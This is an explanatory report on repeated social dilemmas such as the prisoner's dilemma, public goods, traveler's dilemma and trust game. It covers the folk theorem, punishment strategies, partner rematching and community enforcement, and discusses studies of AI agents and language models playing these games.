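# Repeated games and cooperation among AI agents with fixed and changing partners

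## Repeated dilemmas and the ways of pairing agents

In a repeated game, players play the same game, called the stage game, many times and can base their choices on what happened in earlier rounds. Game theorists use repeated games to explain why self-interested people, firms and animals often cooperate even when cheating would serve them better in a single encounter. A player who cheats in one round may end up worse off in later rounds. A family of results known as the folk theorem makes this idea precise for players who stay together. Computer scientists now study the same games with AI agents, some of which keep one partner for a long time while others meet a new one each round.

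These games are social dilemmas. Each player gains by defecting, or serving itself at the others' expense, but all would be better off if all cooperated.

### A single round

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how language models behave in social dilemmas, uses a version whose payoffs are small whole numbers. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's payoff first.

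| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns one point more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. But when both players defect, each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. This is because cooperating lowers a player's own score by one point and raises the other's by two. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, since each player then alternates between 3 and 0, an average of 1.5.

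Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

Three other games come up often in work on AI agents, and the numbers here again come from Tewolde and colleagues. In the public goods game, several players decide whether to pay into a common pot, which is multiplied by a fixed factor and split equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. With three players and a factor of 1.5, each unit a player pays in returns only half a unit to that player. Yet if each starts with one unit, they all end with 1.5 when everyone pays and 1 when nobody does.

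In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If they name the same price, both earn it. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. A seller who expects the other to name 5 does best by naming 4, one who expects 4 does best by naming 3, and so on down to 2.

In the trust game, an investor who has already put $1 into another player's business decides whether to add $4 more. The business quadruples whatever it holds, and its owner, without seeing the investor's decision, either splits the proceeds evenly or keeps them. The owner always earns more by keeping them, so a prudent investor holds back, and each player ends with $4 when each could have had $10. The game fits the definition of a social dilemma only loosely, because an investor who could count on an even split would have no temptation to hold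 back.

### Many rounds

In theory, repetition alone does not lead players to cooperate if both know which round is last. Both defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to affect. Since nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in long games of fixed length, people behave much as they do when the end is open, except in the last few rounds.

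Theorists usually avoid a known last round by leaving the end to chance. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. With δ at 0.8, the value in the main *CoopEval* experiments, a game lasts five rounds on average, and the players never know whether they are in the last one. The mathematics is the same if the game never ends but players value a payoff in each round at δ times the same payoff one round earlier. A high δ can therefore represent a long relationship or patient players.

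A strategy in such a game is a full plan of what to do after every possible history. Two strategies matter most here:

- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the round before.
- Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects, then defects for ever.

*Game theory in biology* cites a 1965 book by Rapoport and Chammah, on students playing many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, that already mentions tit-for-tat. The strategy became famous when it did well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Grim trigger is older than tit-for-tat. John Nash described it in a brief comment on Flood and Dresher's draft report and pointed out that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

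Each of these strategies contains a threat, and a threat deters only if the player who makes it would carry it out. Nash equilibrium does not ensure this, because it tests strategies only along the path that play takes. Subgame perfect equilibrium, a concept of the economist Reinhard Selten, requires the strategies to be best responses to one another after every possible history, including histories that should never occur. Grim trigger meets this requirement when δ is high enough. Once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best response to permanent defection is to defect.

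Tit-for-tat does worse than its reputation suggests. Suppose δ is 0.8 and one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, by mistake or on purpose. In the next round, the victim defects in return, while the first defector cooperates because the victim had cooperated before. The players then keep taking turns defecting, and the victim collects 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which is worth about 8.3 points in expectation. If the victim cooperates instead of retaliating, both return to 2 points a round, which is worth 10. The victim therefore does better by not retaliating, even though two tit-for-tat players who never deviate are in Nash equilibrium at this δ.

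### Who meets whom

In the games described so far, the victim of a defection can always respond in the next round. Whether the victim gets that chance depends on how the game pairs its players, and there are four main ways to do this.

With a **fixed partner**, a player faces the same co-player for the whole repeated game. This is the usual setting for direct reciprocity, in which a player treats its co-player according to how that co-player treated it. To do this, a player needs only its own memory.

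With **rematching and no records**, players switch to a new co-player after every round or after some rounds, and they don't learn what that player did before. A defector can therefore escape its victim's retaliation. The victim can still defect against its next co-player, but that would punish someone who did nothing to it. The retention probability q is the chance that a pair stays together for the next round, given that there is one. At q = 1 the partner is fixed. If the game continues with probability δ = 0.8 and q = 0.5, a victim has a 40% chance of facing the defector again in the next round, ignoring accidental reunions, which are rare in a large population.

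With **rematching and records**, co-players still change, but a record of their past behavior is available. This allows indirect reciprocity, in which a player treats a co-player according to how that co-player treated others. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) observe in *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* that people respond both to what others have done to them and to what those others have done to third parties. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* contrasts direct reciprocity, which relies on one individual's memory of a partner, with indirect reciprocity, which relies on a whole group's memory. The group needs a way to maintain that memory, such as gossip or a public review system. If this works, players other than the victim can punish a defector, which economists call community enforcement.

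How a player is judged can depend on how much the record contains. Suppose Bo defected in the last round. A first-order record shows only that defection. A higher-order record also shows what Bo's partner had done earlier, and if that partner was a known defector, Bo may have been punishing rather than cheating. Without this information, a player who punishes on behalf of the group looks the same as a cheat. Conversely, a player who cooperates with everybody, cheats included, has a spotless first-order record but leaves the punishing to others. Tewolde and colleagues test language models with both kinds of record, rematching the players after every round.

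In the last arrangement, players have **a partner they may leave**. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* adds a third move, opting out, to the repeated game. A player who opts out gets a new opponent but a lower payoff than mutual defection would bring. Players can leave to punish a partner, as people often do after a betrayal. They can also leave to escape punishment, since a player who defects once against a grim-trigger partner otherwise faces defection for the rest of the game. In some models, pairs separate by an automatic rule rather than by choice. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) compares four such rules, including always staying, always switching, and "Out-for-Tat", under which a pair stays together only if both cooperated.

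### Changing partners within a game or between games

When experimenters report that agents "met many partners", they can mean two different things. One is rematching, in which an agent plays each round with a different co-player. If it defects in round one of a five-round game, its co-player from that round is paired with someone else by round two. Unless there are records of past play, the agent cannot trace any consequence to its defection.

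The other is training with varied partners, where the co-player changes only between whole repeated games. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents play prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, each with a single co-player. In half of these games the co-player is another learning agent. In the other half it is a simple program defined by five randomly drawn numbers, which set its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent that defects in round one may well face retaliation in the remaining 99 rounds, so the threat of punishment is still there. But the agent can't rely on learning the behavior of one particular partner. It isn't told who it is facing and must work this out from how the co-player plays.

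(A game of exactly 100 rounds has a last round, so the argument from the known end applies to it in principle. Weis and colleagues take 100 rounds to be long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game were endless.)

Both kinds of change can also appear in one study. In *CoopEval*, every language model plays against every other model, but each match-up lasts for a whole game under repetition, while co-players change after every round under reputation. The models cooperate much less under reputation. This finding is about rematching and gives no reason to expect the same from agents whose partners change only between games.

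### Learners and language models

The AI agents in these experiments are mostly of two kinds. One is the reinforcement learner, which has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action, and training changes this policy through reward. In the model of Russell and colleagues, the policy is a single number, the chance of cooperating. After each game of several rounds, the learning algorithm makes an action more likely the higher the rewards that followed it. The learner does not reason about threats, so future punishment can influence it only if co-players punish during training, often enough for the loss to show up in its rewards.

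The policy must also be able to respond to what the partner did, and a policy that is just a single number cannot. In the same model, agents that always stay with their partner end in defection on average, just as agents that always switch do. A fixed partner has the opportunity to retaliate, but no partner in this model ever adjusts its behaviour to the other agent's.

A language model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, normally stay fixed during the game. The experimenter describes the game in words, shows the model a history of play and asks for the next move, so any adaptation happens within the conversation. Tewolde and colleagues tell each model to maximize its own total points and show it the last three rounds, with neutral labels in place of "cooperate" and "defect". Unlike a simple reinforcement learner, a model in this position can in principle take into account a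 threat that nobody has yet carried out. But because the history is so short, a defection that nobody responds to is no longer shown after three rounds.

The two kinds of agent overlap. The learners in Weis and colleagues' work are sequence models, which read the whole history of a game and predict what comes next, as language models do with text. Reward changes their weights slowly from game to game, but they adjust quickly to their co-player within each game.

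Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma immediately earns a player one extra point. Whether the player later loses more than that depends on who meets it next, what that partner knows, and whether that partner has any reason to punish. A fixed partner knows about the defection firsthand, while a stranger knows only what any available records show. A partner who is free to leave may do so before the punishment begins. Whether the threat of future punishment works therefore depends partly on how agents are paired.

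## What the folk theorem proves for players who stay together

The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players who stay together can sustain cooperation, as well as many other outcomes, as an equilibrium of the repeated game. It is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew the basic result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem covers the players' average payoffs per round, provided they meet two conditions. First, the payoffs must be feasible, meaning that the players can produce them through some mixture of the stage game's outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both players can average 2, but they can't both average 2.5, because no outcome gives them more than 4 points in total.

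The payoffs must also be individually rational, meaning that each player gets more than its minimax payoff. This is what a player gets from its best reply when the others choose the actions that make that reply worth as little as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst a partner can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect as well, so the minimax payoff is 1. No equilibrium can give a player less than its minimax payoff on average, because the player could do better by playing its best reply in every round.

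Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, begin with the classical version. If the players care enough about the future, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff are the average payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. In the proof, players follow a plan that yields these payoffs, and if one of them deviates, the others hold that player to its minimax payoff forever. When the discount factor δ is close to 1, the loss from this punishment outweighs any gain from a single round. The players also need to see what the others did to know when to start punishing and whom to punish.

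In this version, punishing may hurt the punishers, who might then prefer not to do it. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, avoided this problem with a milder threat. If anyone deviates, all players switch to an equilibrium of the one-shot game and play it in every later round. Nobody has a reason to depart from that equilibrium, so the threat is credible and the strategies are subgame perfect. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that Friedman himself was concerned only with Nash equilibrium. Grim trigger is this threat applied to the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues also state a theorem of this kind for repeated play, in which players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to some one-shot equilibrium.

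Friedman's threat of returning to the one-shot equilibrium can't sustain every payoff that the classical folk theorem allows. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce. In the Stackelberg outcome, one firm produces a lot and the other produces less in response, earning less than it would in the one-shot equilibrium. The second firm would gain from a return to that equilibrium, so the threat can't deter it from deviating.

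Fudenberg and Maskin wanted credible threats for these cases too. Earlier theorists had found such threats for players who don't discount the future. A player who deviates suffers for a while, a player who fails to punish it suffers in turn, and so on. This scheme can fail when players discount. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, a punisher loses 2 points every round it holds an opponent to a payoff of 0. It will do this only if threatened with a harsher punishment, and whoever carries out that punishment must be threatened with a still harsher one. But discounting makes distant rounds count for little, so there is a limit to how harsh a punishment can be, however long it lasts.

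For two players, their solution is to make both suffer together. After any deviation, each player holds the other down for T rounds, and then both return to the original plan. If anyone deviates during those T rounds, the count starts again. Suppose we shift the payoffs so that the minimax payoff is 0. Let v be a player's average payoff under the plan, m its payoff in each punishment round, and M the most it could get in any one round. From the start of the punishment, its average payoff is

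w = (1 − δ^T)m + δ^T v.

The strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium if w is greater than 0 and v is greater than (1 − δ)M + δw. Under the first condition, a player does better to accept the punishment than to resist it, because resisting delays the return to v. Under the second, a player gains less from one round of cheating than they lose from the punishment that follows. Fudenberg and Maskin show that when δ is close enough to 1, some T satisfies both conditions.

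With three or more players, the result can fail. Suppose three players each pick one of two options, and all of them get 1 if the three picks match and 0 if they don't. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by picking different options, so an average payoff of 0.1 meets both conditions of the theorem. Yet Fudenberg and Maskin prove that no subgame perfect equilibrium of this game gives the players less than 1/4 on average. However the players choose, at least one of them can get 1/4 or more in the current round by changing its pick. The others can't punish that player later without hurting themselves just as much, since all three always receive the same payoff. The theorem holds if the players' payoffs can vary independently, because the group can then reward those who punished without rewarding the player they punished.

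These complications don't matter for the four dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues use, because the one-shot equilibrium in each gives every player exactly its minimax payoff. Friedman's threat is therefore as harsh as any threat can be, and the remaining question is how patient the players must be for it to work.

### How much patience cooperation takes

Suppose all players use grim trigger. Call a player's payoff c when everyone cooperates, d when it makes its most profitable defection, and p in each round of punishment. Defecting once gains the player d − c right away. From the next round on, it loses c − p in every round that takes place. The next round happens with probability δ, the one after that with probability δ², and so on. These probabilities add up to δ/(1 − δ), so the expected loss is (c − p) × δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is an equilibrium if the gain is no greater than the loss:

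d − c ≤ (c − p) × δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms with δ gives

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The thresholds in this table were calculated for this report from the payoffs of Tewolde and colleagues, as were the other worked numbers below without a named source.

| Game | Everyone cooperates (c) | Best defection (d) | Punishment (p) | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
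| Public goods, three players, factor 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Traveler's dilemma, prices 2 to 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Trust game, business owner | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.625 |

In the public goods game, a player who keeps its unit also gets a third of the pot that the other two fill, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2. In the traveler's dilemma, undercutting a price of 5 by naming 4 earns 4 plus the bonus of 2, a gain of only one point. The player then loses three points a round in the price war that follows, so it needs little patience to resist undercutting. The trust game requires the most patience, because an owner who keeps everything gains 10 at once and then loses 6 a round when the investor stops adding money. Only the owner needs this patience, since the investor gains nothing by holding back from an owner who shares.

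No other punishment could lower these thresholds, because a defector can always secure its minimax payoff. Tewolde and colleagues describe their δ of 0.8 as comfortably sufficient. At that value, a defector can expect four more rounds, over which it would lose 4 points after gaining 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, and 24 after gaining 10 in the trust game.

The set of equilibria can change abruptly at the threshold. Fudenberg and Maskin give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, many others appear, including grim trigger.

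All of this assumes that players remember a defection for as long as they need to. The language models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments see only the last three rounds. Suppose that punishment also ends after three rounds and that both players then go back to cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains one point and loses one point in each of the next three rounds, if the game lasts that long. The condition becomes

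δ + δ² + δ³ ≥ 1,

which requires a δ of about 0.544. With two rounds of punishment, the threshold would be 0.618. A single round would never be enough, since δ would have to reach 1. In the trust game, three rounds of punishment require a δ of about 0.734, which is much closer to the 0.8 used in the experiments.

Players who can see only recent rounds can still punish a defection forever. Suppose each player defects whenever any defection is in view. After the first defection, both players defect in the next round. Those defections are in view in the following round, so both defect again, and this continues forever. With a fixed partner, this rule brings the threshold back down to 0.5. Memory limits therefore matter less than they might seem to, provided that somebody responds before the original defection drops out of view.

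### A known last round

If the players know which round is last, reasoning backwards from the end leads them to defect throughout. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, adds that in the prisoner's dilemma this is the only Nash equilibrium outcome, not just the only subgame perfect one, so even threats that nobody would carry out can't sustain cooperation. If an equilibrium did include cooperation, a player who cooperates in the last round where anyone does could gain a point by defecting instead. Its partner couldn't respond by defecting more, because both players already defect in every later round.

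Theorists have found two ways around this. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson proposed in 1982 that players may be slightly unsure what kind of opponent they face. Fudenberg and Maskin turned the idea into a general theorem, and their proof is easy to follow in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player thinks there is a small probability ε that its partner is committed to grim trigger, even in rounds where this makes no sense for a self-interested player. With n rounds left, defecting now earns at most 3 points, followed by 1 point in each remaining round, for a total of n + 2. Cooperating until someone defects earns 2n if the partner is committed. If it isn't, the worst case is 0 now and 1 point a round afterwards, or n − 1. Cooperating is therefore better if

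ε × 2n + (1 − ε)(n − 1) > n + 2,

which simplifies to n > 3/ε − 1.

If ε is 10%, ordinary self-interested players cooperate as long as at least 30 rounds remain. That covers at least the first 71 rounds of a 100-round game and the first 971 of a 1,000-round game. The number of rounds without this guarantee depends only on ε, so any unravelling at the end takes up a smaller share of a longer game. If ε is 1%, though, cooperation is guaranteed only while at least 300 rounds remain.

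This result depends on what the theorist assumes the committed player is committed to. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in two-player games, different assumptions about this unlikely partner can support any of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows in an endless game. A small doubt about one's partner can therefore restore cooperation or support a much worse outcome, depending on what the partner might be committed to.

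The second way around the problem comes from Benoit and Krishna, who showed in 1985 that a known end need not prevent cooperation if the single round has more than one equilibrium. For example, suppose the prisoner's dilemma had a third move, quitting. If both players quit, each gets −1, and if only one quits, each gets −2. Mutual defection and mutual quitting are now both equilibria of the single round. In a two-round game, the players can agree to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, unless someone defected in the first, in which case both quit. Cheating gains a player one point in round one but loses two in round two, which leaves the player worse off. This doesn't work in the four dilemmas in the table, because the single round has only one equilibrium payoff, so the players have nothing worse to threaten in the last round.

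### Mistakes and hidden moves

Grim trigger's severity makes it an ideal threat in theory but a problem once players make mistakes. Suppose a player who means to cooperate accidentally defects 5% of the time. At δ = 0.8, a game between two grim-trigger players is then worth about 8.4 points to each, compared with 10 if they never slipped and 5 if they always defected. At δ = 0.99, they average only 1.09 points a round, barely more than the 1 point they would get by defecting from the start. A long relationship is supposed to make cooperation easier, but it also leaves more time for a first accident, after which grim-trigger players never return to cooperation. If the same players defected for only three rounds after each accident and then started over, they would average about 1.74 points a round. That threat would still deter deliberate cheating, because a cheater would gain about one point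 and then lose about two.

Here the players see each accidental defection and know who committed it. Cooperation is harder if they see only a result that depends on both everyone's actions and chance, such as a market price or the size of a common pot. According to Fudenberg and Maskin, earlier work by Radner, Myerson and Maskin showed that even two very patient players may then fall short of what perfectly patient players could achieve.

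*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which the theorem still holds. The main one is that the game has some combinations of actions where one player's deviation can always be told apart from another's, because the two never lead to the same probabilities of the public results.

In a public goods game, for example, players who see only the size of the pot can't tell who failed to contribute. They can still deter free-riding if everyone stops contributing after a shortfall, but this also punishes the innocent. If the pot sometimes runs short by chance, they will end up punishing when nobody cheated. If the evidence points to one player, the group can punish that player in a way that benefits the others, without having to give up the gains from cooperation.

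In other settings, each player sees only part of what happens. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, considers players in a fixed network who can observe and message only their neighbors. The theorem holds for every game on the network (given enough variety in the payoffs) if and only if removing any one player would leave the others connected. Three players in a triangle meet this condition, but three in a line don't, because the middle player could block or alter news of a defection.

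Much of Benso's proof deals with lying. Players have a motive to accuse an innocent neighbor, because the strategy rewards them for punishing a deviator. The proof therefore attaches random numbers to messages as a kind of signature, so that players can trace false reports. In equilibrium, players cooperate until someone deviates, then spread the deviator's name, punish that player and finally reward those who followed the plan. This is much more complicated than the simple threat of grim trigger, and it assumes that sending messages doesn't lower players' payoffs and that they can keep track of all this.

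### The work of finding an equilibrium

The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but someone still has to find one. In 2005, Michael Littman and Peter Stone published an efficient algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium of any repeated two-player game in which players care about their long-run average payoff. The algorithm requires calculating how harshly each player can punish the other, which is a standard calculation with only two players.

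With three or more players, calculating the harshest punishment is no longer standard, because the punishers have to coordinate against one player while each makes its own random choices. Repetition adds many equilibria, but Borgs and colleagues proved in 2010 that finding even one in these repeated games is, in the worst case, about as hard as finding one in a one-off game, and nobody knows an efficient method for that.

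This worst-case result has little bearing on simple social dilemmas. In the public goods game, the payoff table shows that contributing nothing is an equilibrium and that everyone is better off if all contribute. Those two facts are enough to construct a grim trigger strategy for any number of players. The difficulty is more relevant to large games with no obvious punishment, where a cooperative equilibrium is of little use if the players can't find it.

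### Permitting cooperation without predicting it

In most applications, the larger problem is that there are too many equilibria. Tewolde and colleagues point out that permanent defection remains a subgame perfect equilibrium when the game is repeated. This is true however patient the players are.

There are also many outcomes in between, some very uneven. Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates while the other defects in two rounds out of every five. The first averages 1.2 points per round and the second 2.4. Both get more than their minimax payoff of 1, so this is also an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. The exploited player puts up with this because the alternative is permanent mutual defection.

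Jessica Taylor gives a much more extreme example in a 2023 post, *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*. A hundred prisoners each set a dial between 30 and 100 degrees, and the temperature they all experience is the average of the dials. Everyone wants it to be as cool as possible. In a single round, each prisoner would choose 30, so there is no dilemma.

Now suppose the prisoners play repeatedly, and everyone starts with the dial at 99. If anyone goes below the required setting, the required setting in the next round is 100. Otherwise it is 99. A prisoner who turns its dial down to 30 for one round lowers the average from 99 to 98.31, a gain of 0.69 degrees. In the next round, everyone suffers 100 degrees instead of 99, a loss of one degree. If the prisoner keeps its dial at 30 forever, the other 99 prisoners keep theirs at 100 and the temperature settles at 99.3. A sufficiently patient prisoner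 does worse either way than by obeying, so everyone stays at 99.

Taylor presents this as a Nash equilibrium among infinitely patient players, but it is also subgame perfect whenever δ is at least 0.7. A prisoner who refuses to join the punishment can cool the room by at most 0.7 degrees, and the next round is then at 100 degrees instead of 99. So the objection that nobody would carry out such an absurd punishment doesn't rule out the equilibrium.

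Many readers still objected. Several couldn't see why anyone would punish a person who had just made everybody better off. Others replied that following a rule is a Nash equilibrium as long as no single player can gain by breaking it while everyone else follows it, even if the rule has no sensible purpose or origin. One commenter compared the example to honor killings, where parents may kill their own child partly because they expect punishment if they don't.

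A stronger objection was that the equilibrium is fragile. If just two prisoners keep choosing 30, the temperature is 98.6 even when the other 98 choose 100, so the two are better off than under the rule. Others might well notice and join them. One reader therefore suggested looking for a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can gain by deviating together. This rules out everyone choosing 99 but allows everyone choosing 30. Another reader noted that the game has equilibria at every temperature from 30 to 99.3, so calling something an equilibrium hardly narrows down what will happen.

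The critics are right that real people would be unlikely to end up at 99 degrees in this game, where their interests coincide completely. But the example still shows that the folk theorem doesn't explain how players arrive at one equilibrium and not another. Predicting an outcome requires further information about the players, such as how they communicate, what they learn and what they expect of each other.

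Communication could help players cooperate, since two players stuck in mutual defection would both gain by agreeing to start afresh. But it also weakens grim trigger, because players who know they can talk their way out of the punishment have less reason to fear it. A punishment is harder to negotiate away if the victim benefits from it. Suppose that a defector must cooperate for one round while its victim defects, after which both go back to cooperating. The victim earns 3 points in that round, so it has no reason to call off the punishment. The defector accepts a payoff of 0 because refusing would only postpone the return to 2 points a round. This also works when δ is at least 0.5.

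Expectations matter even when both players know that cooperation is possible. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma believes that its partner will either use grim trigger or always defect, and must choose between the same two strategies. Compared with always defecting, grim trigger loses one point in the first round against a partner who always defects, and gains δ/(1 − δ) − 1 points in total against a partner who uses grim trigger. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if the probability of meeting another grim-trigger player is at least (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is 25% at δ = 0.8 and about 11% at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.5, where the theorem first allows cooperation, it is 100%, so any doubt about the partner makes defecting the better choice.

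## Theory when partners change and nobody keeps records

When partners change and nobody keeps records, a defector may never face its victim again. Cooperation can sometimes survive even then, but with drawbacks that game theorists have worked out in some detail. As before, the examples use the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and calculated figures without a named source are this report's own.

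### When only the victim can punish

Suppose partners change only some of the time. Each player uses grim trigger against its current partner and makes a fresh start with each new one. A player who defects gains one point at once, then loses one point in each later round with the same partner. For such a round to happen, the game must continue, which has probability δ, and the pair must stay together, which has probability q. The expected loss is therefore δq/(1 − δq), the formula for a fixed pair with δq in place of δ, and cooperation is an equilibrium if

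δq ≥ 0.5.

With δ at 0.8, q must be at least 0.625. If q is 0.5, a defector expects to lose two-thirds of a point later, which is less than the point it gains. When q is below 0.5, no δ is high enough, so patience can't make up for very high turnover. When q is 0, the victim's threat deters nobody because the victim never gets to carry it out.

This calculation leaves out chance reunions, which matter in small groups. Suppose four players recognize one another and form new random pairs every round. A victim then meets the defector again in one round out of three on average, and the threat of punishment deters defection if δ is at least 0.75. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, call this a targeted strategy because the victim punishes only the defector. If the players are anonymous, the victim can't tell whether its new partner is the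 defector.

The calculation also assumes that partners don't know when they will part. *Cooperation in Temporary Partnerships* (Camera and Gioffré, 2024) gives the example of employees who move from team to team at regular intervals. If partners know that they will part after four rounds, the victim of a defection in the fourth round can't punish it. The argument from a known last round then applies within each partnership, and both players defect in every round.

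### Punishment that spreads through the group

Players in Benso's network can pass on the name of a deviator. Anonymous strangers don't know the name, so they can only respond by changing how they treat everyone they meet. Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that this can be enough to sustain cooperation. Under his contagion strategy, a player cooperates until it sees a defection in one of its own games, then defects against everyone forever. Defection therefore spreads through the group until the original defector repeatedly meets players who defect against it. Although this spread also harms many innocent players, the prospect of it can deter the first defection.

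The smallest example has four players, Ada, Ben, Cal and Dee, who form new random pairs every round. Suppose Ada defects against Ben and gets 3, while Cal and Dee cooperate with each other. From the next round on, both Ada and Ben defect. With probability 1/3 they meet each other in that round, get 1 each, and defection doesn't spread. With probability 2/3 they meet Cal and Dee. Ada then gets 3 again, but all four players defect from the following round on, so she gets 1 in every round after that.

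Let L be Ada's expected gain or loss, compared with getting 2 in every round, from the start of a round in which only she and Ben defect. Then

L = (2/3) × [1 − δ/(1 − δ)] + (1/3) × [−1 + δL].

In the first bracket, Ada meets Cal or Dee, gains a point and then loses a point in every later round. In the second, she meets Ben, loses a point and starts the next round in the same position. Solving for L gives

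L = (1 − 3δ)/[(1 − δ)(3 − δ)].

Ada's first defection gained her one point, so she does no better by defecting if 1 + δL is zero or less. Multiplying this out gives

2δ² + 3δ − 3 ≥ 0,

which holds when δ is at least about 0.686. A fixed pair needs only 0.5. At δ = 0.8, Ada ends up about 1.5 points worse off for having defected, whereas against a fixed partner she would be 3 points worse off.

Camera and Casari's general formula for four anonymous players gives the same condition. In their game, a defector gains 5 points and then loses 15 in each round of mutual defection, which lowers the threshold to 0.443. If all four players could see every defection and responded at once, the threshold would be 0.25. Much of the extra patience is needed because contagion takes time to reach everyone.

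### Larger populations

A defector gets 3 points from each cooperator it meets and 1 from everyone else, while cooperation would earn it 2 points a round. Defecting therefore scores more only if the defector meets cooperators in more than half of the rounds it can expect to play. In a larger population, a defector takes longer to run out of cooperators.

| Players, in new random pairs each round | Lowest δ at which contagion deters defection |
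|---|---|
| 2 (a fixed pair) | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.686 |
| 6 | 0.742 |
| 8 | 0.773 |
| 12 | 0.806 |
| 100 | about 0.89 |

A δ of 0.8 is enough for eight players but not quite for twelve. The required δ rises slowly with population size because the number of defectors can double every round, so defection can reach 100 players in as few as seven rounds. But no δ below 1 works for every population size. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, point out that Kandori proved cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the population grows and impossible in the limit.

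Duffy and Xie keep the population at twelve and vary the size of the groups that play together each round. With δ at 0.9, the repeated game lasts ten rounds on average. They calculate that when players meet in pairs, a player who starts a contagion of defection can expect to meet cooperators in about three of those ten rounds. When all twelve play in one group, that player meets cooperators only in the first round, because everyone has seen the defection by the second. So for patient players, cooperation among strangers is easiest to sustain when they meet in the largest possible groups.

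Population size matters more when information is poor. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) studies large groups in which everyone sees the same imperfect signal of what the N players did. If K measures how much information the signal carries, players can do little better than they would by ignoring the future when (1 − δ)N/K is very large. Since 1/(1 − δ) is the expected number of rounds, this happens when the number of players far exceeds the total information they can expect to receive. To avoid this for a given K, the expected length of the game must grow at least in proportion to the population. When players see their own partners' moves perfectly, the expected length that contagion requires grows much more slowly, from about three rounds for four players to nine for 100.

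### Whether victims would punish

Contagion must meet two conditions: no player wants to start it, and a player who has seen a defection is willing to spread it. The table covers only the first. A victim may hesitate to spread the defection, because doing so destroys cooperation it could still benefit from.

Suppose Ben meets Cal in the round after Ada cheated him. If Ben cooperates instead of defecting, he gives up a point, but Cal goes on cooperating for another round. Ben has a one in three chance of meeting Cal again in that round, when he could get 3 instead of 1 by defecting. His expected gain is at most two-thirds of a point, so he does better to defect straight away.

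In a large population, Ben gains more by holding back. If he does, three players will be defecting in the next round instead of four. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round, so this delays the collapse by about 0.4 rounds (the base-2 logarithm of 4/3). A full round's delay is worth 2 points to him. If he is very patient, holding back therefore gains him about 0.8 points, slightly less than the one point he gives up, so he still punishes. If defecting against a cooperator earned 2.5 points instead of 3, holding back would gain him about 0.6 points and lose him 0.5, so he would keep cooperating. Oddly, a weaker temptation to defect makes the contagion strategy less credible, because the victim gives up less by not retaliating.

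Kandori avoided this problem by assuming that a player loses a lot by cooperating with a defector. The victim then defects to protect itself. But in a large population, the victim's next partner is very unlikely to be a defector, so the loss has to be huge to make defecting worthwhile. With 100 very patient players and a temptation of 2.5, a player would have to lose around 12 points by cooperating with a defector, instead of one. In *Lecture 16*, a set of slides on community enforcement, Pei (2023) calls the required loss implausibly large for big populations.

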